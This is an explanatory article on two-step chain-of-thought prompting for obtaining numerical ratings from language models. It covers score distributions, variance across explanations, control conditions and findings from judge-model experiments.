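# Asking a language model to explain before it rates: two-step chain-of-thought prompting and its effect on numerical scores

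## Background: how language models give ratings and why they are asked to reason first

Two-step chain-of-thought prompting is a way to get a numerical judgement from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The first prompt asks the model to explain how it would judge something, such as an essay, a moral situation or the chance of an event. The second prompt includes that explanation and asks for a graded judgement (a rating or score) on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100. A direct rating is given without a written explanation first, while an explanation-first rating comes after the model has written its reasons, in one prompt or two. Researchers compare the two to find out how the explanation affects the number.

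### From tokens to a score

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a number $z_t$ for each token $t$ in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, write the step as

$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

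where $s$ is all the text so far and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The system then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A low temperature $T$ makes the likely tokens more likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more even; as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token only, not of the whole sequence. A greedily decoded explanation therefore may not be the one the model is most likely to write.

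When the next token should be a score, the model's probabilities for the score tokens form a score distribution. The model usually assigns some probability to other tokens too, so researchers rescale the score probabilities to add up to one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for yes/no verdicts by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Suppose a model rates two essays from 1 to 5. For essay A, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 3 and 0.4 to a 4. For essay B, it assigns 0.6 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 2. Greedy decoding returns the most likely score (the mode), so both essays get a 3, although the mean is 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistency when models score text. The probabilities are also an imperfect measure of the model's uncertainty. In an experiment on rating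 news summaries, *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) found that the model put nearly all its probability on one answer, and addressed this by raising the temperature to 10 before taking the mean.

An explanation complicates the picture, because the score now depends on which explanation the model happened to write. If $e$ stands for an explanation, then

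$$p(\text{score} \mid \text{item}) = \sum_e p(e \mid \text{item})\; p(\text{score} \mid \text{item}, e)$$

A single rating given after an explanation reflects only one term of that sum. If half of the possible explanations focus on an essay's argument and lead to a 4, and the other half focus on its grammar and lead to a 2, the model may look certain of its score whichever explanation it writes.

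### What people use the ratings for

Language models' ratings are most often used to judge text. A judge model is a language model that rates or compares pieces of writing, often the output of other models, in place of human raters, who would be slower and more expensive. A good score is one that agrees with the human raters, but this agreement is limited because people disagree among themselves. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested judge models on a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot replies. The human judges were unanimous on only 1,132 of the 1,814 items.

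Researchers also ask models survey and moral questions, such as how acceptable an act is or how appropriate a behaviour is. These questions have no answer key, so researchers usually compare the model's answers with people's. The choice of people therefore matters, and a model can match their average while missing how widely they differ. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) makes this kind of comparison, correlating the ratings of GPT-4, then a leading model, with those of human participants.

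Predictions are different because they can eventually be checked against what happens. A good probability is high for events that happen and low for those that don't. In practice the outcome is often unavailable, so predictions are compared with expert judgement instead. Camuffo and colleagues describe work in which language models rated business models on their likelihood of success. Single ratings were often inconsistent and biased. Averages over several language models and prompts came closer to the judgement of human experts, but this doesn't show that they were closer to how the businesses turned out.

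Whatever its use, a measuring instrument should give about the same reading twice, but Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices of wording, context or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. So if scores change when a researcher adds a request for an explanation, some of the change may come from the new wording rather than from the reasoning.

### Four measures of agreement

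Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose a teacher gives five essays the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives them 60, 62, 64, 66 and 98 out of 100. The numerator of $r$ is 80 and the denominator is 100, so $r$ is 0.80. The model puts the essays in the same order as the teacher, and $r$ is below 1 only because the model's last mark is so far above the others.

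Spearman's rank correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between marks. It replaces each mark with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, which here is 1. Both the Pearson and Spearman correlations would stay the same if the model took 20 points off every essay, so neither measures overall harshness.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when the true answer is yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives survival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two firms that survive, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that close. The model scores the surviving firm higher in three of the four possible pairs of a surviving firm and a closed one, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

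The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. For the same four firms, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.175; a forecaster who always answered 0.5 would get 0.25. Halving all four probabilities preserves their order, so the AUC stays at 0.75, but the Brier score worsens to 0.23 because the survivors now have probabilities of only 0.45 and 0.30. An explanation can easily improve one of these measures and worsen another.

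### Where chain-of-thought came from, and where it helps

Asking models to reason before they answer took hold with arithmetic problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed eight worked examples before each question. In one, a man with 5 tennis balls buys two cans of 3, and the example spelled out the addition instead of giving only the answer, 11. The models then wrote out their own steps. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, more than doubled for the largest models. The gain was very small or negative on single-step problems, and models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not benefit. Kojima and colleagues showed the same year that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples.

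Wei and colleagues ran two controls that matter for ratings. In one, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, and accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. In the other, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and accuracy again did not improve. In arithmetic, then, the improvement comes from the content of the text before the answer. For ratings, the equivalent of the first control is a rating-first order, in which the model gives the number before the explanation, so the number cannot depend on it.

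Chain-of-thought helps much less outside symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised performance by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same split, and they attribute the benefit mainly to carrying out calculations and tracking intermediate results. Ratings seldom require either. The few results on graded judgement in their collection are mixed. A dialogue-rating dataset showed large gains, two papers on essay scoring showed none, and models got better at stating how confident they were.

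### Reasoning models and the missing direct answer

Developers have since trained models to reason at length by default. Many of these models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they reply. In a 2025 report on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School reported that asking for step-by-step reasoning still helped models without this training, especially older or smaller ones, but made almost no difference for models with it. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found a similar pattern on GSM8K with three mid-sized models from 2024. The step-by-step phrase added 2.3 points for each of the two models with stronger mathematical training and 14.1 points for the third, a general-purpose model.

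Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, make a strong case that much of the decline in those gains occurs because models already reason without being asked. They report that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They obtained direct answers either by requesting the answer alone or by forcing it, which meant starting the reply for the model and cutting it off after a few words. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over requested answers and 16.0 over forced answers, because it had worked through most of the problems even when asked for only the answer. The larger figure is not a pure measure of reasoning either, since an unnatural opening can impair a model's answers.

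Models probably behave this way less often with a five-point scale; if they did it as often, it would be a serious problem for research on ratings. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, looked for explicit reasoning in the replies of six models. With the reasoning mode off or at its minimum, it appeared in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and nearly all replies to open questions. A firm request for the answer alone cut those shares to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. A rating scale is most like multiple choice because it lists the options, so a request for only the number should usually get one. The experiment did not include ratings, though, so this is worth checking.

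According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so a reply containing only a number may follow pages of reasoning. Switching reasoning on also does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, often answered without reasoning at its low-effort setting.

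The benefit of reasoning mode also varies by model. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on a test of obscure facts from 20.1% to 41.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 23.0% to 25.9%. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off on some simple tasks with strings of letters.

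### Change, improvement and faithfulness

Suppose a judge model gives an essay a 3 when asked for a score directly, and a 4 after writing a paragraph that praises the essay's structure. We would need separate evidence to show that the model thought harder, that it noticed the structure, and that it corrected itself.

Comparing direct ratings with explanation-first ratings can determine whether explaining changes the score, even without human ratings, if the comparison covers enough items and repeated runs to rule out random variation in sampling.

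To test whether explaining first improves a model's scores, a researcher needs an outside standard, such as teachers' marks, survey answers or outcomes. If explaining added one point to every essay's score, all the scores would change but their correlation with the teachers' marks would stay the same. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* reports that when the step-by-step phrase was added to the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasons or gave them after the score. A stricter instruction made it give reasons first, but its ratings still agreed with people's less well than direct ratings did.

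An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the answer. A model's explanation may be unfaithful if, for example, it discusses an essay's structure when the essay's length raised the score. Researchers test for this by adding a cue, an irrelevant piece of information, and checking whether it changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Better scores do not show that explanations are faithful, because a model can reach the teacher's mark for reasons missing from its explanation. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but that which computations actually support that answer "remains an open question".

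## The two-prompt procedure, step by step

Kojima, Gu and colleagues introduced the two-prompt procedure in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) so that a program could reliably find the answer in a model's output. Earlier chain-of-thought prompts began with worked examples, which also showed the model how to finish, with a phrase such as "The answer is 11". Without the examples, the model's reasoning could end in any form, so the researchers ran the model twice, once for the reasoning and once for the answer.

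The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second prompt consisted of the first prompt, the reasoning and an unfinished sentence for the model to complete. For arithmetic, the sentence was "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A simple program took the first number in the completion, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, the procedure raised accuracy on a set of multi-step word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions that rely more on judgement than calculation.

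Only small changes are needed to get a rating this way. For an essay, the first prompt could be:

> Here is a student's essay: [essay]
>
> You will later rate how well it argues its case, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). First explain how you would judge it. Do not give a number yet.

The second prompt includes the explanation that the model wrote:

> Here is a student's essay: [essay]
>
> Here is an explanation of how to judge it: [explanation]
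>
> How well does the essay argue its case, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well)? Reply with one whole number and nothing else.

This version ends with a request because chat models reply to messages. The models Kojima and colleagues used continued text instead, so the answer completed a sentence that came right after the model's reasoning.

### What the procedure computes

Let $x$ be the item (the essay and the question about it), $e$ the explanation and $s$ the score. The first step draws an explanation from $p(e \mid x)$, and the second draws a score from $p(s \mid x, e)$. Over many runs, the distribution of scores is the same sum over explanations as before, $p_{\text{expl}}(s \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, e)$.

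Kojima and colleagues used greedy decoding in both steps, so they got one explanation and one answer for each question, not an average over explanations.

The sum need not equal the score distribution of a direct rating, $p_{\text{direct}}(s \mid x)$, even though it has the same form as the law of total probability. That law applies within a single joint distribution of explanations and scores, but a direct rating comes from a different prompt that contains no explanation.

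Suppose a model that rates an essay directly gives it a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3, for a mean of 3.3. When the model explains first, half of its explanations focus on the argument, and it then gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1. The other half focus on the grammar, and it then gives a 2 with probability 0.8 and a 3 with probability 0.2. Over all explanations, the probabilities are 0.45 for a 4, 0.15 for a 3 and 0.40 for a 2. The mean falls to 3.05, and 2, which the model never gave when rating directly, is now the second most common score.

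There is some evidence that models' beliefs shift like this. If a perfectly consistent reasoner thinks about a question without learning new facts, its belief afterwards should on average equal its belief beforehand, since otherwise it could have predicted the change and made it at once. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how far models depart from this standard. Reasoning moved their beliefs in a direction predictable from their starting beliefs, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. Entrenchment was stronger on questions from a debate forum, where values matter, than on forecasting questions, where more entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores. Many ratings also depend on values, so direct and explanation-first ratings may well differ on average.

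The variance of the scores helps to decide how many explanations a study needs. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(s \mid x) = \text{E}_e\big[\text{Var}(s \mid x, e)\big] + \text{Var}_e\big(\text{E}[s \mid x, e]\big)$$

The first part is the variance in scores after the same explanation, and the second is the variance in the average score across explanations. In the essay example they are 0.125 and 0.7225, so about 85% of the total variance comes from differences between explanations. A researcher who drew a hundred scores after one explanation would miss that 85%. If the researcher instead generated ten separate explanations and took the mean of the score distribution after each, the standard error of the overall mean would be about 0.27 points.

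Kojima and colleagues reported that sampling many lines of reasoning and taking the most common answer raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google model, from 43.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. For ratings, a mean often makes more sense than a majority vote, because a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1, while arithmetic answers are either right or wrong.

### Choices that can change the score

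A researcher can ask for the number in the same conversation as the explanation or paste the explanation into a new one. In a new conversation, the explanation no longer appears as the model's own earlier reply, so the model could be more likely to disagree with it. Researchers should therefore report which method they used.

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer as consumers how likely they were to buy a product, then compared the results with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys. In the direct condition, the model replied with a number from 1 to 5. In the two-step condition, it wrote a short statement about whether it would buy the product, and a new instance of the same model turned the statement into a number in a fresh conversation.

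GPT-4o scored 0.26 with direct ratings and 0.72 with the two steps, on a measure where 1 means that its ratings are spread over the scale exactly as people's are. Its ranking of the products improved less, from about 80% to 85% of the highest correlation that the noise in the human data allowed. But the second prompt also contained examples of statements and the ratings they might deserve, and Maier and colleagues found that these examples were necessary to avoid the narrow spread of the direct ratings. We therefore can't credit the improvement to the written statement alone. The statement was also closer to an answer in words than to an explanation, since "I would probably buy this" is almost equivalent to a rating of 4.

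The second prompt can also leave out the item. The score then comes from $p(s \mid e)$ instead of $p(s \mid x, e)$, so the item can affect it only through the explanation. This guarantees that the explanation matters, but the model can no longer consider anything the explanation omits. If the second prompt includes the item, the model can correct a poor explanation, but it can also ignore a good one.

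Repeating the item may change the answer by itself. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven models each prompt twice in a row, with no reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never fell significantly. This is probably because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so it can use the end of the question to process the start only when the question is repeated. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference (5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties), perhaps because reasoning often begins by restating the question. An explanation that summarises an essay before judging it may help in the same way, even if its reasons are poor.

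A study that rates several qualities of each item also has to choose whether to ask for all the ratings in one request or in separate requests. Camuffo and colleagues had four models rate business models on a list of criteria, either all together or one at a time, with 30 samples per condition. Scores on many criteria differed significantly between the two methods. A direct rating of one quality is therefore a poor control for a two-step procedure that asks for five at once.

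The format of the answer can matter more than the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tried two endings for the answer prompt on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. With an ending written for yes/no answers, accuracy was 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it. With the plain ending "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, so reasoning gave no benefit. Ratings can have the same problem. If a model replies "On a scale of 1 to 5, I would give this a 4", a program that takes the first number will record a 1. The conditions with and without reasoning should use the same final request and the same rule for extracting the rating, and the study should report the number of replies from which the rule could not extract a rating.

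Finally, an explanation may already contain the score. If it ends "so this essay deserves a 4", the second step may just copy the 4. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this kind of copying in mathematics by giving models correct worked solutions that ended with a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in 1%.

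In a related test, Garcia put errors into the last third of each solution. This cut a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points when the solution included a final answer line, but by only 4 points without that line. Larger models may copy more when rating essays than they did in these tests, because an essay has no correct mark to recalculate. The simplest precaution is to ask for no number in the first prompt, delete any that appears, and check whether the scores change. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a phrase like "an excellent essay" still implies a score near 5.

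### Comparisons that isolate the text

Direct and explanation-first ratings could differ because of what the explanation says about the item, the extra text itself, or the changed request. Each control below rules out some of these causes.

| Control condition | What comes before the number | What a difference from explanation-first ratings shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | The item and a request for a number | The procedure as a whole changes the score |
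| Rating-first | The item and a request for a number, then an explanation | The change does not come only from the request to explain |
| Neutral filler | The item and meaningless text as long as the explanation | The change does not come only from the length of the text |
| Another item's explanation | The item and an explanation written for a different one | The match between explanation and item matters |

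The rating-first control works because the model computes the probabilities for the number only from the text before it, so nothing it writes afterwards can change the number. The control fails if the model reasons before it gives the number, or if the program records a revised number from the end of the explanation instead of the first one. If the model rates a second essay in the same conversation, its explanation of the first can also affect the second score.

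Rating-first answers can still differ from direct ones because the prompt differs. In the university lecture *Text rationales, Chain-of-thought*, Durrett describes an experiment that compared prompts with and without explanations in their worked examples. On a synthetic reading test, text-davinci-002 answered 72.0% of questions correctly without explanations and more than 80% with them, whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Some of the benefit therefore came from the examples, not from the text the model wrote before answering.

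If the score comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. Putting the explanation first, however, doesn't prove that it influenced the score. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a model's conclusion may already be settled before it produces its reasoning.

Filler text tests whether extra length alone can change the answer. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did not help the models of 2022, and Leviathan and colleagues found that padding the prompt with full stops did not help either. But Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that filler can help some recent models. The models had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler after the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the filler counted from 1 to 300, and dots or dummy Latin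 text had about the same effect.

Filler can also hurt accuracy. On generated arithmetic problems, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised accuracy to 68.3%. Greenblatt notes that the benefits may be limited to arithmetic, and if so, they would matter little for ratings. A rating study should still compare filler with a direct rating, and preferably test more than one kind of filler.

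Another item's explanation is a closer match than filler because it has the vocabulary and tone of a real judgement, but it also carries a verdict. If a strong essay is paired with the explanation of a weak one, its score may fall because the text is negative, even though the text contains nothing true about the essay. Shuffling all the explanations at random keeps the average tone the same, so a researcher can check whether scores follow the essay or the borrowed text. It is best to exchange explanations among essays on the same topic, since a model may disregard an explanation about school uniforms when the essay is about climate policy.

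*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a finer set of comparisons for tasks with a right answer. It compares a direct answer with answers given after the model's own reasoning, correct reasoning supplied from outside, reasoning with a small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. A rating has no equivalent of correct reasoning, but a researcher can change one claim in an explanation, or supply an explanation someone else wrote, and see whether the score changes.

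### Requested and forced direct answers

These comparisons are harder to interpret if the direct rating already contains reasoning. Ariel and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often this happens when questions have right answers. They tested 29 models with up to 35 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The main tests were GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition math problems), and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language). A fourth test, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

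Each model answered every question in three ways, with chain-of-thought, with a requested answer and with a forced answer. For the requested answer, the prompt asked for the answer alone. For the forced answer, the researchers began the reply and cut it off after 16 more tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names. They repeated all three methods with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

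The requested answers were often not direct. They ran past 16 tokens 43% of the time on GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. A judge model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers and found a reasoning step in about two thirds of the long ones in mathematics, but in at most 1% of the short ones. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time. For the same questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%. So the requested answers, which were meant as a control, already had much of the benefit that researchers wanted to measure. Even when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were long.

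The same weakness affects the 16 of 20 published comparisons that left models free to reason. Their prompts asked for only the answer, showed examples with answers alone, or just posed the question. Switching from requested to forced direct answers also reversed which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought in about one pair in five.

A short calculation explains most of the gap between Qwen4-Max's two gains on 398 MATH-500 questions, 2.7 points over requested answers and 16.0 over forced ones. Let $C$ be accuracy with chain-of-thought, $F$ accuracy with forced answers, and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be

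$$(1 - w)(C - F)$$

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain of about 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points. That is close to the 2.7 points observed.

Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply is also an imperfect control, because it can change more than the amount of written reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely showed any working when asked for only the answer, but its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its reply.

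The study measured accuracy, not ratings, and models gave long answers more often to harder questions, so its percentages don't apply directly to ratings. Of the four tests, HotpotQA is probably the best guide, because chain-of-thought made little difference to its results, as Sprague and colleagues found for most tasks outside mathematics and logic. On average, chain-of-thought scored 0.9 points higher than requested answers on HotpotQA and 1.3 points lower than forced ones. If explaining has a similarly small effect on ratings, the choice of control could determine whether it seems to help or hurt.

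Researchers can reduce the problem by starting the reply with "Rating:" and accepting only the next token. With some models, they can also insert an empty reasoning block, so that the reply begins as if the reasoning were finished. If neither is possible, they should at least report the exact wording of the request and how many replies contained more than a number. Including examples with bare answers also helps. On GSM8K, five such examples cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%. In a rating study, though, the scores in the examples could influence the model's own.

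The procedure is harder to apply to flagship models whose reasoning users can no longer turn off, because these models may reason at length before replying, even when the reply starts with the rating. A researcher can still test whether a visible explanation changes the score of a model that has already reasoned. But if the score stays the same, the explanation may have had no effect, or the earlier reasoning may already have changed the score in the same way. Ariel and colleagues mention a new type of system, called a decision model, which scores a fixed set of options in one pass and writes no text. It would give a direct rating, but it can't serve as the control for a flagship because it is a different model. For now, the cleanest comparisons need a model that lets the researcher turn off reasoning and write the start of the reply, and their results may not hold for the flagships.

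## Reading the number after the explanation: narrower scores and lost information

Once a model has written an explanation, it usually puts most of its probability on a single score. Some of this concentration arises because the distribution is computed after only one explanation and leaves out how much scores differ between explanations, which makes the model look more confident than it is.

### Why the distribution narrows

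Suppose a model writes a favourable explanation of an essay with probability 0.6 and a critical one with probability 0.4. After the favourable explanation, it gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 3 with probability 0.1. After the critical one, it gives a 2 with probability 0.8 and a 3 with probability 0.2. The overall probabilities are 0.54 for a 4, 0.14 for a 3 and 0.32 for a 2, so the mean is 3.22.

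Let $m_e$ be the mean score after explanation $e$, and $v_e$ the variance. A variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so the mean of $s^2$ after explanation $e$ is $v_e + m_e^2$. Averaging this over the explanations and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the two-part split used earlier, known as the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{E}[v_e + m_e^2] - (\text{E}[m_e])^2 = \text{E}[v_e] + \text{Var}(m_e)$$

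The scores have a mean of 3.9 and a variance of 0.09 after the favourable explanation, and a mean of 2.2 and a variance of 0.16 after the critical one. The first term is therefore 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.118, and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 × (3.9 − 2.2)² = 0.694. The total variance is 0.812, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.90, compared with only 0.3 after the favourable explanation and 0.4 after the critical one.

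The second term can't be negative, so the average variance after an explanation is never larger than the total variance. This is true even if the explanations are nonsense, so a narrow distribution doesn't show that the model has extracted any information about the essay. Comparing explanation-first ratings with direct ones requires an experiment, because direct ratings come from a different prompt, which the law doesn't cover.

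The narrowing can hide real differences between essays. Suppose the model writes the favourable explanation for a second essay with probability 0.9, and everything else stays the same. The second essay's mean is then 3.73, half a point above the first. If greedy decoding produces the favourable explanation for both essays, both get a mean of 3.9. The difference disappears because the essays differed only in how likely the model was to write each explanation. If the researcher draws one explanation at random for each essay, the second essay has the higher mean 36% of the time, the lower mean 6% of the time and the same mean 58% of the time.

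Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which narrowing improved numerical reasoning. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so disagreement between lines of reasoning is mostly error. But an essay can have a good argument and bad grammar, so a score of 3.22 may describe it better than a 4 or a 2 given with high confidence.

### What happened with judge models

Wang and colleagues measured the narrowing in judge models and tested whether it made the judgements worse. They used GPT-4o, two small general-purpose models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging. The models judged pairs of chatbot replies for which the better reply was already known: 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the 1,132 unanimous pairs from MT-Bench already mentioned.

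The models scored each reply alone from 1 to 9, scored both replies in one prompt, or chose the better reply (pairwise ranking). In the explanation-first condition, the same prompt included an instruction to write a short explanation before the judgement, and the model generated this explanation by greedy decoding. A model earned one point for picking the better reply and half a point for a tie.

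Taking the mean of the score distribution gave better results than taking the most likely score in 42 of 48 comparisons, and most of the advantage came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench replies directly, the most likely scores tied for 17% of pairs. Comparing the means picked the better reply in 72% of those ties. Since a tie already earns half a point, this should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 4.0. The same calculation for Llama, which tied on 35% of pairs, gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. On a scale of 1 to 99, the most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

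Explaining first removed much of the spread that made the mean useful. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single RewardBench replies, converted to the nine-point scale, was 0.82 points when it rated directly and 0.31 after an explanation. For Llama, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48. The researchers measured the spread for these two models, and it was always narrower after an explanation, on both datasets and with all three ways of judging.

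The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, when each model scored one reply at a time.

| Judge model | Most likely score, explanation first | Most likely score, direct | Mean score, explanation first | Mean score, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

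Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points when using the mean score, but by only 1.4 points when using the most likely score. A researcher who records only the number the model prints could therefore wrongly conclude that explaining makes little difference to accuracy.

Across both kinds of scoring, direct ratings did better than ratings given after an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons using the mean. That count treats the four parts of RewardBench as separate tests. A later version of the paper counts RewardBench as one test, and direct ratings did better in 14 of 16 comparisons.

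Pairwise ranking was the one setting where explaining first helped, though not for GPT-4o on RewardBench. Without an explanation, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two texts at once is hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread. When the small models instead scored both replies in one prompt, they did much better without an explanation, perhaps because scoring each reply is already a step of reasoning.

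The experiment used one prompt for each condition, short explanations and models from 2024. It also compared the full distribution of direct ratings with the distribution after a single explanation. In the essay example, these would have standard deviations of about 0.9 and 0.3, and the second leaves out most of the model's uncertainty. So the results show that one explanation is often worse than none, but an average over many explanations might still do better than a direct rating.

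### Averaging and voting

The simplest remedy is to average the mean scores that follow several explanations. In the essay example, the standard error of this average is 0.48 with three explanations and 0.24 with twelve. A researcher who can't see the probabilities can instead draw one score after each explanation and average those, which raises the standard errors only to 0.52 and 0.26.

Averaging is a variant of self-consistency, a majority vote over sampled answers that worked well on arithmetic word problems. In the essay example, 4 has a probability of 0.54, so as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on 4 and the average on 3.22. Voting also discards the spread of the scores, even though it requires many samples.

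Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) found in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* that extra votes can increase the error. Their judge models reasoned about two translations or two chatbot replies, then voted for the first, the second or a tie. Once the reasoning was written, the votes were so predictable that the researchers ignored the probabilities and only counted votes. They coded the three labels as 1, −1 and 0, and measured the average distance from the correct label. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, going from 4 votes to 12 reduced the error of a majority vote on both translation tests but increased it on all six tests from RewardBench 2.

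A majority vote treats a 5–4 result the same as a 9–0 result. It also accepts declared ties as real, although the share of ties depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With three slightly different prompts, Gemini declared a tie in 12%, 21% and 38% of cases.

Dadkhahi and colleagues corrected for both problems by calibrating the votes. Suppose that out of $n$ votes, $a$ are for the first text, $b$ for the second and $c$ for a tie. The method computes a margin $d$ and a measure of ties $t$:

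$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{a+1}{b+1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c+1}{n+1}$$

The margin is 0.09 for a 5–4 result and 1.15 for a 9–0 result. The method then assigns probabilities to the three possible labels in the proportions

$$e^{\beta d} \;:\; e^{-\beta d} \;:\; e^{\eta + \gamma t}$$

for the first text, the second text and a tie. The researchers fitted $\beta$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ to a small set of examples with known labels, so the method learns how much a tie vote from that model means. Finally, it chooses the label with the smallest expected error, which works out to naming a winner only if that text's probability is above one half.

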